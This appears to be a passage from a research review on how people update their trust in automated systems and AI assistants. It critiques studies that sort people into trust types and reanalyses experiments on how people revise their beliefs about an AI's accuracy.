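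Checking every alarm and accepting every all-clear would have been far better than either. On average across the conditions, the detector gave an alarm in 52% of trials, and Bayesian decision makers checked the photographs in 51%. Many of them may have been following this policy, but the average alone can't confirm it, because it would be the same if half of the group checked on nearly every trial and the other half almost never did.

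Disbelievers must have checked many of the all-clears as well. If they checked every alarm and used their remaining checks on all-clears at random, they checked about 26 all-clears in 100 trials. Roughly one all-clear in eight hid a threat, so they would have found about three threats that a person who checked only alarms would miss. Whether finding three more threats justifies a worse score on the joystick task depends on the consequences. For a real security team, a missed intruder could easily matter more than an unsteady drone, and the same rate of checking would then be prudent. That rate would be much harder to justify with a detector that was right 99% of the time.

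The oscillators' ratings were by far the hardest to predict, yet the oscillators followed and checked the detector at almost the same rates as Bayesian decision makers. Their behaviour may have been steadier than their ratings, or they may have alternated between periods of following and checking that averaged out. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing how often each person checked just after their rating dropped sharply with how often they checked just after it rose sharply.

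### Disbelievers may start out distrustful

Chung and Yang's fitted values suggest that many disbelievers already distrusted the detector before they saw it fail. The group's fitted trust before the first trial was about 0.18, compared with 0.64 for Bayesian decision makers, so much of their distrust seems not to have come from errors in the experiment.

The gap may still have come from errors participants saw in practice. Before the experiment, they completed eight practice trials with equal numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so the detector was wrong half the time. Chung and Yang told them that this was only an illustration and that the real detector's reliability would differ. Some participants may have discounted the practice errors as instructed, while others may have carried the impression over to the real detector. Trust ratings before and just after the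 practice trials would show how much of the gap already existed when people arrived.

A low start also does not explain why trust stayed low. If a detector is right about two-thirds of the time, trust in the Beta model stays near 0.18 only if a failure counts about nine times as much as a success, or if the starting opinion is extremely firm. Disbelievers must therefore differ from the Bayesian decision makers in how they respond to evidence as well as in their starting trust, unless they are rating something other than overall reliability, such as the reliability of the alarms, most of which were false in the condition with ten threats.

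Judged by model fit, disbelievers are almost as "Bayesian" as the Bayesian decision makers, although their trust ratings are lower. The model's average error was 0.064 for disbelievers and 0.057 for Bayesian decision makers, a difference of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Bhat and colleagues also describe their disbelievers as having small prediction errors and generally low trust. The good fit may be partly due to the scale, since ratings that stay near the bottom have little room to differ from a low prediction.

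The experiment by Bhat and colleagues provides some evidence that disbelievers' low slider ratings reflect low trust, not just an unusual way of using the slider. Disbelievers also scored significantly lower than Bayesian decision makers on both trust questionnaires given at the end. Bhat and colleagues, like Chung and Yang, found that disbelievers expected less of automation before they used it.

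### Good model fit does not require updating

A participant who never updates their trust can be classified as a Bayesian decision maker, although Guo and Yang describe this group as people whose trust responds to the system's performance and stabilises with experience. A small prediction error is supposed to identify such people, but it can also occur when trust never changes. For example, a participant might rate trust at 0.70 after every trial, whatever the detector does. The Beta model can reproduce this series almost perfectly with large starting totals and tiny weights. The participant would then have an error near zero and fairly high trust, and would be grouped with the Bayesian decision makers.

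The group may include many people who had stopped paying attention or very few, because prediction error alone cannot distinguish them from people who learn smoothly. A better test would compare two forecasts for each person, one from the Beta model and one that repeats the person's average rating. There is evidence that the person was responding to successes and failures only if the Beta model's forecast is clearly better.

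Guo and Yang's dataset could also help show whether people whose trust stayed flat were learning about the system, because participants estimated the drones' reliability as well as rating their trust after every trial. If these people's estimates followed the drones' record, they had learned about the system without changing their trust in it. If their estimates also stayed flat, that would suggest they were not learning, or not bothering to report what they had learned. The clustering used only the trust ratings.

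### Oscillators are the people the model fails to predict

The average prediction error for oscillators in Chung and Yang's experiment was 0.243, or about 24 points on a 100-point scale. A model that always predicted 0.50 would have an error of about 0.29 for a person who marked the scale at random. The 14 oscillators made up 11% of the sample but accounted for a third of the total prediction error. Chung and Yang acknowledge that the group needs a different prediction model.

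Oscillators are defined by a bad fit, so they may have nothing else in common. Some could be fast learners. At a reliability of 66%, prediction-error learning with a constant rate of about 0.4 would produce swings as large as the average oscillator's fitting error. Others could be marking the scale carelessly or reacting to the kind of error the detector made, and some might have changed their minds about the detector during the five-minute break after trial 50.

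In the house-search experiment, oscillators were significantly more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, which fits several of these accounts. Following advice that seems good one minute and bad the next could be frustrating, and so could answering the same question 100 times over 50 minutes. Irritation may also make people answer less carefully. Bhat and colleagues measured frustration only at the end, so it is unknown whether the frustration or the oscillation came first.

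Oscillators also trusted the drone less than Bayesian decision makers did, giving it lower scores on both final questionnaires. Their scores were higher than those of disbelievers on one questionnaire and not significantly different on the other. Their trust was unsteady, and many of them also ended with a fairly poor opinion of the system.

Bhat has since begun work on the hypothesis that oscillators forget, in a project that Bhat's research website calls *Trust Dynamics with Discounting of Performance History*. In a simple version of discounting, the two running totals in the Beta model shrink by a fixed proportion before each new outcome is added. The totals therefore stop growing, and new outcomes keep their influence. If each total keeps 70% of its value from one trial to the next, and successes and failures have equal weight, the model eventually becomes identical to prediction-error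 learning with a rate of 0.3. If such a model fitted most oscillators well, they could be given a name that describes how they learn, and those it still could not predict would remain a miscellaneous group.

### Average weights can mislead

Guo and Yang found that most people gave failures more weight than successes, which seems to conflict with the results of Chung and Yang's later experiment. Among the 91 Bayesian decision makers in that experiment, the average fitted weight was 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure. Taken at face value, this means they responded slightly more to successes.

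A failure would nevertheless change their trust more than a success would, because their trust started above one half. For a person with these average weights, a starting trust of 0.64 and starting totals that add up to 20, a success raises trust by 0.036, to about 0.68, while a failure lowers it by 0.055, to about 0.59. At these weights, failures have the larger effect when trust is above about 0.54, and successes do when it is below that. The same person could therefore show a negativity bias while trusting the detector and a positivity bias after losing confidence in it, even if they weigh the evidence the same way throughout.

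*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found the same dependence on the level of trust using a different model. In its experiment, people watched a robot clear objects from a table and could step in to stop it. They lost more trust after a failure when their trust was higher, and gained more after a success when it was lower. The researchers used a linear model with separate coefficients for each outcome, which allows this pattern but does not require it, so the pattern is unlikely to be only a by-product of the Beta formula.

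The average weights may not match any individual's weights. In a group of ten, for example, nine people might give a success a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 2, while the tenth gives a success a weight of 13 and a failure a weight of 1. The group averages would be 2.2 for successes and 1.9 for failures, almost exactly those of the Bayesian decision makers, although nine of the ten people weigh failures twice as heavily as successes. Guo and Yang's statement about most people and Chung and Yang's averages could therefore both be true of the same sample.

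Another problem is that the weights have no fixed unit. Multiplying a person's two starting totals and two weights by ten leaves every predicted level of trust unchanged and only narrows the predicted range of ratings around it. People with very steady ratings tend to get large values for all four numbers, so they count for more in a group average than people with noisier ratings. The ratio of a person's failure weight to their success weight avoids this problem, so the median ratio and the share of people whose ratio exceeds 1 would show much better how a typical member of the group treats an error.

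Averages of the starting totals can be just as misleading. If one person starts with α = 1 and β = 9, and another with α = 90 and β = 10, their starting levels of trust are 0.10 and 0.90, which average 0.50. Averaging α and β first and then calculating trust gives 0.83, because the second person's α and β add up to ten times as much as the first person's.

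## Studies that sort people differently, and whether the types are real

Researchers who sorted people by measures other than prediction error and average log trust have found two, four or six groups, or a number that changed from task to task. Their choice of measures largely explains which groups they found.

### Followers and preservers, confident and sceptical people

*On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (2020) grouped people by how they behaved with an automated decision aid on a reconnaissance mission. It used partially observable Markov decision processes, which treat trust as a hidden state that researchers infer from a person's actions. *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* describes such a model for a similar task. In that model, trust and workload change with the aid's reliability, the transparency of its display and the presence of danger.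 Researchers estimate how likely a person is to move between states and to take each action in each state. For example, one group might have a 10% chance of moving from high to low trust after an error, and another a 60% chance.

Two models represented the sample best. The study called one group followers, who had a high propensity to trust automation, and the other preservers, who had a low one. Here "propensity" describes groups derived from models of behaviour, not the questionnaire trait of the same name. Oscillators would be hard to find with this method because a person whose trust swung widely could look like someone who changes state often, or like an unpredictable follower or preserver.

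*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) used trust ratings from people recruited online, who watched a simulated self-driving car pass through ten intersections. They pressed the spacebar when they wanted to take over and rated their trust after each intersection. The errors were harsh braking, in which the car began to slow less than 25 metres from the stop line instead of more than 60.

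Liu and colleagues analyzed 138 people, describing each by 12 features. Nine features measured how high trust was, such as at the start or at intersections with pedestrians, and only three measured how fast it changed before an error, at the error and during recovery. They condensed the 12 features into three combined scores and grouped people by running k-means on those scores. They called 102 people "confident" and 36 "skeptical". The skeptical group started with lower trust, lost it faster after harsh braking and trusted the car less during recovery.

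Nine of the 12 features measured the level of trust, so a split between high and low trust was the most likely result. No feature measured how much ratings swung around their trend, so oscillators were unlikely to form their own group. Liu and colleagues also pooled drives in which 60% or 80% of the stops were smooth, so some people may have been sceptical because they had a worse drive.

### Groups from traits, single decisions and questionnaires

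A US Army study grouped people mainly by what they were like before they used the automation. In *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) put 19 people in a driving simulator with automation that controlled either speed alone or speed and steering, and that worked well or badly. They grouped participants by age, the Big Five traits, responses to uncertainty, and baseline trust, stress and workload. They chose the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that balances how well a model fits the data against how complex it is. This gave four groups of six, six, three and four people.

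Neubauer and colleagues then compared how trust changed across the groups. The group most prone to anxious reactions to uncertainty lost more trust when the automation was unreliable, especially when it also steered. The oldest and most outgoing group reacted less. The effect of reliability differed significantly between groups on one trust questionnaire (p = 0.013) but not quite on the other (p = 0.064).

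This design could show that traits predict updating, but 19 people are far too few for it. Describing four groups on 13 measures requires 52 averages, and one group had only three members. The outcome also wasn't independent of the grouping, because baseline trust helped define the groups and the outcome was the change from that baseline. People who happened to give a high first rating therefore had more room to drop.

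*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) models single decisions, reanalysing data from people who judged loan risk, diabetes or income with an AI's recommendation. In the model, a person forms a judgement, averages their own confidence in the AI's answer with the AI's displayed confidence, and decides whether accepting the answer is worth the risk. The types differ in how they form the first judgement, how large they perceive the penalty for being wrong to be, and how sensitive they are to the difference between accepting and rejecting.

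| Task | Type | Share | Perceived penalty | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 26% | 0.81 | 2.41 |
| Diabetes | II | 74% | 0.92 | 4.72 |
| Loan risk | I | 29% | 0.44 | 3.24 |
| Loan risk | II | 38% | 0.52 | 4.73 |
| Loan risk | III | 33% | 0.66 | 7.25 |
| Income | I | 13% | 0.61 | 1.83 |
| Income | II | 87% | 0.93 | 4.40 |

Lu and colleagues label the shares as percentages of the population, but their model assigns types to decisions, so one person can act as type I on one case and type II on the next. The model also doesn't include learning, so it describes how people rely on an AI, not how they revise their trust after an error. The loan results look especially like a continuous scale, because the three types have similar shares and come in the same order on both parameters. Dividing a single range of caution into thirds would produce roughly the same pattern.

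Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed people in China and the United States about four aspects of trust: emotional attachment, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They found six profiles among 1,426 respondents. People in the largest (53.7%) had high trust of every kind and saw little risk. Another 24.7% were moderate on everything, and 4.6% had low trust and saw high risk. The remaining 17% fell into three mixed profiles, including one of people who considered AI competent but felt no attachment to it.

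Sun and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their profiles can't show how anyone's trust changes. Some of the profiles may also be artifacts of the method, which assumes that the four scores are unrelated within a profile. Across all respondents, the scores were clearly correlated, and the model can reproduce that correlation only by placing profiles at low, middle and high points along the same line. The three uniform profiles, which contain 83% of respondents, fit this pattern.

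| Study | What went into the grouping | Does it use changes in trust? | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* | Models of each person's behaviour with a decision aid | Yes, inferred from actions | Followers, preservers |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 features of trust ratings during a drive | Partly, in 3 of the 12 | Confident, sceptical |
| Neubauer and colleagues | Age, personality, response to uncertainty, baseline ratings | No | Four |
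| Lu and colleagues | Single decisions made with AI advice | No | Two or three, depending on the task |
| Sun and colleagues | One questionnaire on four aspects of trust | No | Six |

A low-trust group appears in every study that grouped people largely by their level of trust. Disbelievers, preservers, sceptical people and the most distrustful survey respondents all fit this description, but the group's share of the sample varied from 5% in Sun and colleagues' study to 19% in Chung and Yang's and 26% in Liu and colleagues'. Oscillators appeared only when researchers used prediction error as a measure. People clearly differ in how much they trust automation, but that doesn't mean there is a gap between distrustful people and everyone else.

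### Why k-means finds groups in a smooth spread

K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests. Suppose people's average trust is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a researcher asks for three groups, k-means divides people near 33 and 67, and the researcher could easily name the groups distrustful, moderate and trusting. If the total squared distance between people and their group's centre is 100 with one group, it falls to 25 with two groups, 11 with three, 6 with four and 4 with five. A plot of these totals drops steeply and then flattens, so it seems to have an elbow at two or three even though there are no groups to find.

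Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, tested this on artificial data, using several published formulas for locating the elbow. When the data contained three well-separated groups, every formula returned three. When the data were a single bell-shaped cloud, the formulas returned from three to 21 groups. The elbow rule can help count groups that are plainly separate, but it can't show that the data contain any groups. This limitation applies to all three laboratory studies that found Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

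The silhouette score, which Bhat and colleagues used as a second check, does no better on this point, because it needs a second group for comparison and so can't be calculated for just one. It gave three groups for Schubert's single cloud of data. Liu and colleagues tried two to six groups and chose two, which had the highest average silhouette, 0.45. Splitting a single bell curve in the middle would give about 0.55, but the score tends to be lower when the data have more dimensions. A fairer benchmark would be smooth artificial data with three components, like the data Liu and colleagues used.

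Liu and colleagues also report that the two groups differed significantly on all 12 features. That was almost guaranteed, because they had used those features to form the groups. Schubert gives the same warning about significance tests on groups formed by k-means.

Two other methods, BIC and the gap statistic, can return a single group. The gap statistic compares how much the distances shrink in the real data with how much they shrink in simulated data without groups. Both methods correctly found one group in Schubert's bell-shaped cloud, but they returned between nine and 25 groups for evenly spread points. BIC in this form assumes that each group is bell-shaped, so it may need several groups to fit any other shape. Average log trust is likely to have a long tail because very low ratings affect it strongly, and a method like this could turn the tail into a separate type.

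### Better evidence for types

A convincing test would compare a model with types to one in which people differ only by degree. Liu and colleagues took a step towards this by comparing separate models for confident and sceptical people with a single model for everyone. The separate models reduced the squared error in predicted trust by 29% or 31%, depending on the kind of model. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style reduced it by at most 11%.

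This is good evidence that one model does not suit everyone and that demographic groups capture little of the difference, but it is weak evidence for two distinct types. Splitting people into two groups improves prediction even when they vary continuously. If people's trust followed a single bell curve, dividing them 26% to 74% and predicting each group's average would remove about 55% of the variance. Liu and colleagues also formed the groups using ratings from the whole drive, including ratings the models then had to predict. For a new driver with only two or three ratings, the improvement could be smaller.

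Lu and colleagues found that their mixture model usually predicted decisions better than other kinds of model, such as logistic regression. But they tried only two to six types and did not report a version with one, so the improvement may have come from how they modelled a decision rather than from having several types.

Neubauer and colleagues allowed for a single group, but they also fixed in advance how similar members of a group should be. They chose a fairly high similarity, which favours more groups. Sun and colleagues' BIC was still improving at eight profiles, the most they reported, so they chose six based on other tests and on which profiles made sense.

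Researchers can also check whether groups are stable by repeating the analysis on many random subsets of the participants and counting how often two people who shared a group still do. A group of three drivers or 14 oscillators could easily disappear when a few people are left out. In a similar check, Sun and colleagues fitted their model to a separate sample of 1,546 people and found similar profiles, so the profiles are probably not an accident of one sample. But stable groups can still be arbitrary divisions of a continuum. For example, if trust scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, K-means with three groups would divide them near 33 and 67 in every large sample.

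The most useful test would be to sort the same people into trust groups twice, using a different automated system each time. No study appears to have done this. The closest evidence is about how consistent people's beliefs about an AI assistant are across tasks. Without a retest, "oscillator" and "disbeliever" describe only a person's trust during one session.

A retest would also have to allow for labels that match by chance. If people received labels at random on two occasions, in the proportions Chung and Yang found, 54% would still get the same label twice. Correlating each underlying measure, such as average trust or the size of the swings, across the two occasions would be more informative because it doesn't depend on where the boundaries between types lie.

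Research on economic games, where people make choices that affect other players' payoffs, has gone further in comparing the same person across settings. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) analysed 9,269 decisions by 1,734 people who had each played at least five roles. It fitted a single profile of one to five continuous dimensions to all of each person's choices. People differed in how many dimensions they needed and in how well any profile fitted them. A simple label may therefore summarise some people well but not others.

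People may also combine strategies instead of belonging to one type. *Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas* (2020) found that a mixture of strategies best described most players, and that three shared strategies were enough for the most accurate predictions. A similar result for trust would mean that people share a few patterns without falling into separate types. Neither study involved automation, so they offer methods and hypotheses for trust research but no evidence about trust in automation.

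### Types as a useful simplification

Groups can be useful even if they have no natural boundaries. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) points out that frequent trust questions disrupt a task, so a system may never collect enough ratings to estimate all of one person's parameters. Identifying the person's group may be easier. Liu and colleagues make the same argument for cars, where a fully personal model would need more data than a manufacturer could quickly collect from a new driver.

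Suppose 26% of drivers are sceptical, and 70% of sceptical drivers but only 15% of confident ones give a first trust rating below 60. One such rating raises the probability that a driver is sceptical from 26% to 62%. The car could then start with predictions weighted towards the sceptical group and revise them as more ratings arrive. Keeping the probability is better than labelling the driver sceptical, because that label would be wrong for 38% of drivers with a low first rating.

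Guo and Yang's fitting method provides much of this benefit without types by combining a new user's ratings with data from earlier users. Its predictions start close to those for a typical user and come to depend mostly on the new user's own ratings as these accumulate. The method also avoids putting people with nearly identical ratings into different groups. Types are worth adding only if they predict a new person's next ratings better than this method does, or if a designer can offer only a few versions of a system and must decide who gets which.

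## Experiments on beliefs about AI assistants

Unlike a trust rating, a belief about how often an AI is right has a correct value, so researchers can say directly whether someone changed it by the right amount. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people for this belief after every answer from an AI assistant and found that they revised it about half as much as a Bayesian learner would. A later reanalysis showed that most individual reports had not changed at all.

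A person's belief about an AI's accuracy helps shape their trust in it, but belief and trust are different, so the person could lower their estimate of the AI's accuracy and still trust it as much as before.

### One assistant, three tasks

The participants were US adults with an average age of 42. Each used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering a question about a picture. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials, and 90% of the picture trials. Each participant completed ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials across the experiment.

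On each trial, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had answered for themselves, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. A person who stopped relying on the AI therefore still received the same evidence as everyone else.

People's reported beliefs about the AI were somewhat related to their behaviour. Among people equally confident in their own ability, a belief 10 points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting the AI answer. Self-confidence 10 points higher was associated with about 14% lower odds.

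### A benchmark fitted to each person's opening opinion

One error should shift a firm belief less than it shifts a guess, so Biswas and colleagues estimated each participant's prior strength, the number of earlier trials that would carry as much weight as their initial belief.

Before each task, participants gave their opening belief. They then imagined that the AI's next answer was correct and said what they would believe after that, and did the same for an incorrect answer. For someone who follows the Beta model with both weights equal to 1, the gap between the two imagined beliefs gives the prior strength:

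prior strength = 1 / (belief after a success − belief after an error) − 1

Take a person who starts at 70 and expects to be at 73 after a success and 63 after an error. The gap is 0.10, so their prior strength is 9. Someone who also starts at 70 but expects to move to 85 or 35 has a prior strength of only 1. The benchmark then changes after each trial as follows:

change = (outcome − benchmark belief) / (prior strength + trial number)

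For the first person, an error on the first trial lowers the benchmark from 70 to 63, as they had predicted. At first, then, the benchmark compares people with their own forecast of how they would react. People can follow it perfectly and still end up far from the truth. For example, a person with an opening belief of 70 and a prior strength of 10 would finish the grammar task at 50, although the AI was right only 30% of the time.

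Many participants gave answers that could not come from any such learner, such as a higher belief after an error than after a success. Under the strictest check, only 343 of the 720 series of reports (one per person and task) had a usable prior strength. The researchers also ran the analysis with looser checks, and with an assumed strength of 5, 10 or 20 for some of the remaining series.

### Updating at about half the Bayesian rate

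Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's reports with the benchmark changes. A slope of 1 would mean that reports moved as far as the benchmark on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that people did not respond. The slope was 0.52 under the strictest check and between 0.47 and 0.49 under the others. When the benchmark fell by 7 points, the average report fell by about 3.5.

Psychologists have long called this pattern conservatism, but some of it may come from how the researchers measured prior strength. If someone has a firm opinion but answers the two hypothetical questions carelessly, their answers may imply a prior strength of 2 when the true figure is 20. The benchmark will then make large updates, and the person's small, sensible updates will look like under-reaction.

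### What people bring to the next task

People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next task with a belief 3.0 points higher, or 4.3 points in a simpler regression. Biswas and colleagues regard any such carry-over as a departure from rationality, because the tasks were unrelated. This standard is harsh, because participants used the same assistant throughout and could reasonably infer something about its general quality from its performance on one kind of question.

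The carry-over itself is harder to establish, because a person who thinks well of AI in general will have a high opinion of the assistant at the end of one task and the start of the next, even if the first task had no effect on them. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the association dropped to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer significant. But this comparison tends to underestimate carry-over when each person moves between tasks only twice, as they did here. Someone who happens to begin the second task with an unusually high opinion will tend to end it with one too, then return to their usual level at the start of the third, which looks like the opposite of carry-over.

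The random task order gives a cleaner test because the accuracy people had just seen didn't depend on what kind of people they were. Each 10 points of accuracy in the previous task raised the next opening belief by 0.9 points, so people who came from the picture task (90% right) began about 5 points higher than those who came from the grammar task (30% right). A person with a prior strength of 10 who updates at half the Bayesian rate would end those two tasks about 15 points apart. Five points is a third of that, which is close to the original estimate, so the carry-over is probably real.

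Propensity to trust also predicted opening beliefs. People who scored one point higher on its five-point scale had opening beliefs 8.4 points higher on average, or 7.3 points higher after the researchers controlled for AI literacy (self-rated knowledge of AI) and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). People with higher AI literacy also had slightly higher opening beliefs. Two-thirds of these opening beliefs came from people who had already watched the assistant do another task, so propensity to trust still mattered after some experience with the assistant.

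### Two-thirds of the reports did not move

An average slope of one half could mean that everyone updates half as much as the benchmark, or that some reports change by the full amount and others not at all. In August 2026, Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to separate these possibilities. They found that 67.3% of reports were identical to the previous one, 9.1% changed by less than 5 points, and the remaining 23.6% changed by 5 points or more.

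The slope rises steadily as unmoved reports are left out:

| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Leaving out series that a "no update" model fits best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only series with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

The researchers selected the reports by movement, which is also what they were measuring. The last figure therefore doesn't show the rate at which people learn once they start paying attention, or that they are nearly perfect Bayesians.

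Suppose the benchmark falls by 5 points after each of two errors. One participant learns at half that rate, so their private belief falls by 2.5 points each time, but they move the slider only when their belief is at least 5 points from their last report. Their report stays the same after the first error and falls by 5 points after the second. Over both trials, the report falls by 5 points and the benchmark by 10, a slope of 0.5. If we drop the trial where the report didn't move, both fall by 5 points and the slope becomes 1, which is twice the participant's learning rate. Another participant who ignored the first error and reacted fully to the second would have given the same two reports. Biswas and colleagues therefore present 0.949 as a description of the reports that moved, not as a learning rate.

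People were more likely to change their reports when an outcome was further from their current belief. Under the fitted model, the odds that someone at 80 would change their report were about 2.2 times as high after an error as after a success. When people with the same previous belief did change their reports, the change was about 19 points more positive after a success than after an error.

### Why a report might stay the same

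The reanalysis suggests that people whose reports stayed the same through all 30 trials had as much reason to update as everyone else. Outcomes differed from their beliefs by 44 points on average, compared with 45 for other people. They also started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as the others did, roughly 30 points. By the end of a task, the others had reduced that distance to 21 points, while those who never changed their reports were still 30 points off.

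Another possibility is that people do learn but, as in the threshold model, don't report small changes. If someone has a belief of 80 and a prior strength of 10, a success on the fifth trial raises the benchmark by only 1.3 points, and few people would move a slider for so small a change. An error on the same trial lowers it by 5.3 points. The reported changes fit this explanation fairly well, since only about 1% of all reports changed by less than 2 points, and nearly three-quarters of the changes were 5 points or more. People who round their answers to the nearest 5 or 10 would produce much the same pattern.

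Boredom may also have played a part. About 37% of reports moved in each of the first three trials of a task, compared with 29% to 33% in later trials. However, the drop is small, and a Bayesian learner's updates also get smaller over time.

None of this rules out real inertia, in which a person sees the error and keeps their earlier belief. Biswas and colleagues say their data cannot separate inertia from unreported learning. An experiment could separate them by paying people for accurate reports or by changing how people report their beliefs. If reported beliefs then stayed unchanged much less often, much of the original lack of movement came from how people reported their beliefs.

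### Which model fits each series, and what the label is worth

The reanalysis also fitted a set of learning models to each person's series of ten reports in each task. Of the 720 series, 656 had a usable benchmark. The table gives the share of series that each model fitted best by BIC. The last column shows how often this method identified the right model in simulations with 25 artificial series per model.

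| Model | Series it fitted best | Share | Recovered in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 233 | 35.5% | 60% |
| Separate rates for good and bad news | 171 | 26.1% | 40% |
| Threshold | 33 | 5.0% | 48% |
| Rounding to a coarse scale | 30 | 4.6% | 4% |
| Partial movement | 25 | 3.8% | 16% |
| Older evidence fades, all evidence underweighted | 24 | 3.7% | 4% |
| All evidence underweighted | 18 | 2.7% | 8% |
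| Standard Bayes | 6 | 0.9% | not reported |
| Five other models | 116 | 17.7% | not reported |

With recovery rates this low, the labels cannot serve as diagnoses. The rates also don't establish how likely an individual's label is to be correct. Suppose that 30% of series come from people who never update and that 60% of these get the right label. If a quarter of all the other series got the same label by mistake, 35.5% of series would carry it, the same share as in the table, but only about half of those labels would be right. The error rate of a quarter is invented, but the published recovery rates don't rule it out.

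BIC also favours simple models when there is little data. The "no update" model has no adjustable parameters, so with ten reports, a model with two learning rates has to reduce the squared error by about 37% to score better. For someone who learned slowly, the reduction could easily be smaller than that.

The results also depend on which models are compared. When Biswas and colleagues added five models that predict each change from the person's previous report, the share of series best fitted by a model with separate learning rates for good and bad news fell from 26.1% to 13.4%. A model whose learning rate changes suddenly partway through now fitted 15.4% of series best. The share for "no update" barely changed, at 34.0%, which makes it the most robust result in the comparison.

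Standard Bayes did badly for a different reason. Like "no update", it has no adjustable parameters, so BIC does not penalise it for complexity. But under this model only 4.9% of reports would have stayed the same, whereas 66.7% of the reports in these series did.

### How 70% and 0.9% can both be right

Chung and Yang classed 70% of their participants as Bayesian decision makers, while standard Bayes was the best model for only 0.9% of the series here. Much of this gap arises because the two groups of researchers defined "Bayesian" differently.

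Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model's four numbers to each person's ratings, whereas the reanalysis uses standard Bayes as a fixed benchmark. The benchmark starts from the person's opening belief, takes its prior strength from their imagined reactions or an assumed value, and counts every success and failure once. Chung and Yang's method would therefore probably class a participant who answers 70 every time as a Bayesian decision maker, while the reanalysis clearly classes them as "no update".

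People who count errors more heavily than successes would also be classified differently in the reanalysis than by Chung and Yang's method. The Beta model weights errors and successes separately, so it can fit these people well. The reanalysis included no Bayesian model with two separate weights, so the model with separate learning rates was often their nearest match. That model and "no update" together account for 61.6% of the series. Chung and Yang's method would have classified an unknown share of these, perhaps a large one, as Bayesian decision makers. Researchers could find out how many by fitting the Beta model to the belief reports, which are public.

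Participants also answered different questions. Chung and Yang asked about trust, which can reasonably fall after an irritating or damaging error even if the person's estimate of the system's accuracy hardly changes. Biswas and colleagues asked how likely the next answer was to be right, and a person who has settled on "about 70%" may see no reason to revise that estimate after one more trial.

The length of the series also matters, because small changes can add up. Someone reluctant to move the slider may never do so in ten trials but may move it several times in 100.

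### People who don't move in one task tend not to move in another

The three tasks also let Biswas and colleagues check whether a person labeled "no update" on one task got the same label on the others, which is a partial substitute for retesting people's trust types.

The "no update" label largely recurred in the same people. Of the 240 participants, 125 never received it, 45 received it in one task, 28 in two and 42 in all three. If the labels had fallen at random, only seven or eight people would have received it in all three. The chance that a person received the label in a given task was 10.7% when neither of their other two tasks had it, 38.4% when one did and 81.8% when both did. In a regression that controlled for the task, its position, opening belief, confidence and accuracy, each one-standard-deviation increase in "no update" in the other tasks multiplied the odds of receiving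 the label in the current task by 4.46.

This is the best evidence so far that some people consistently update less than others. But it comes from a single session with a single slider, so the consistency could reflect a habit of leaving sliders alone rather than a habit of holding on to opinions. Nearly a third of participants also had the label in some tasks but not in others, so it does not divide people neatly into those who update and those who don't. If people were getting tired, having the label in one task might have raised the odds of having it in the next, but it did not.

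Surprisingly, given this consistency, none of the measured traits predicted non-movement. The odds ratio for one standard deviation of each trait was 1.10 for AI literacy, 0.87 for need for cognition and 1.05 for propensity to trust, and none was significant. Propensity to trust did predict people's initial beliefs. It could still have a modest effect on non-movement in either direction, since the reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.3 for that odds ratio, but not an effect close to 4.46.

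### Non-movement and learning in other studies of AI advice

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* has far more data on each person. In its experiment, 377 people judged how likely it was that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, and could revise each judgement after an AI recommendation. They received no feedback, so the experiment concerns how people use advice, not how they learn about the adviser. Only 8.5% never revised a judgement, but another 80.1% revised fewer than half of theirs. Those who never revised were no better at the task than the others, and did not differ significantly in self-confidence or in their opinion of the AI's accuracy.

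*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also sorted participants between two models. In the quasi-Bayesian model, people combine the recommendation with their own judgement roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but may give the recommendation too much or too little weight. In the inertial model, people keep their judgement if it already agrees well enough with the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards it. The study estimates that 32.5% of people are quasi-Bayesian and 67.5% are inertial. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was did not significantly change these shares.

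Those shares depend on there being exactly two types. A person who never revises fits both models equally well, so the data give no basis for assigning them to either type.

Li and Steyvers's results are a reason to be careful about calling someone a poor learner. In their study, 44% of people failed to learn a reversed confidence rule, but fewer than 15% failed by the same criterion in the three conditions where high confidence meant what people expect. People were randomly assigned to conditions, so most of those who failed with the reversed rule would presumably have learned an ordinary one.

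The people who failed still learned something. Like the successful learners, they began by treating the AI's high confidence as a good sign, but by the fiftieth trial their average sensitivity to it was about zero. As a group, they had learned to disregard the AI's confidence, while the successful learners went on to treat high confidence as a bad sign.

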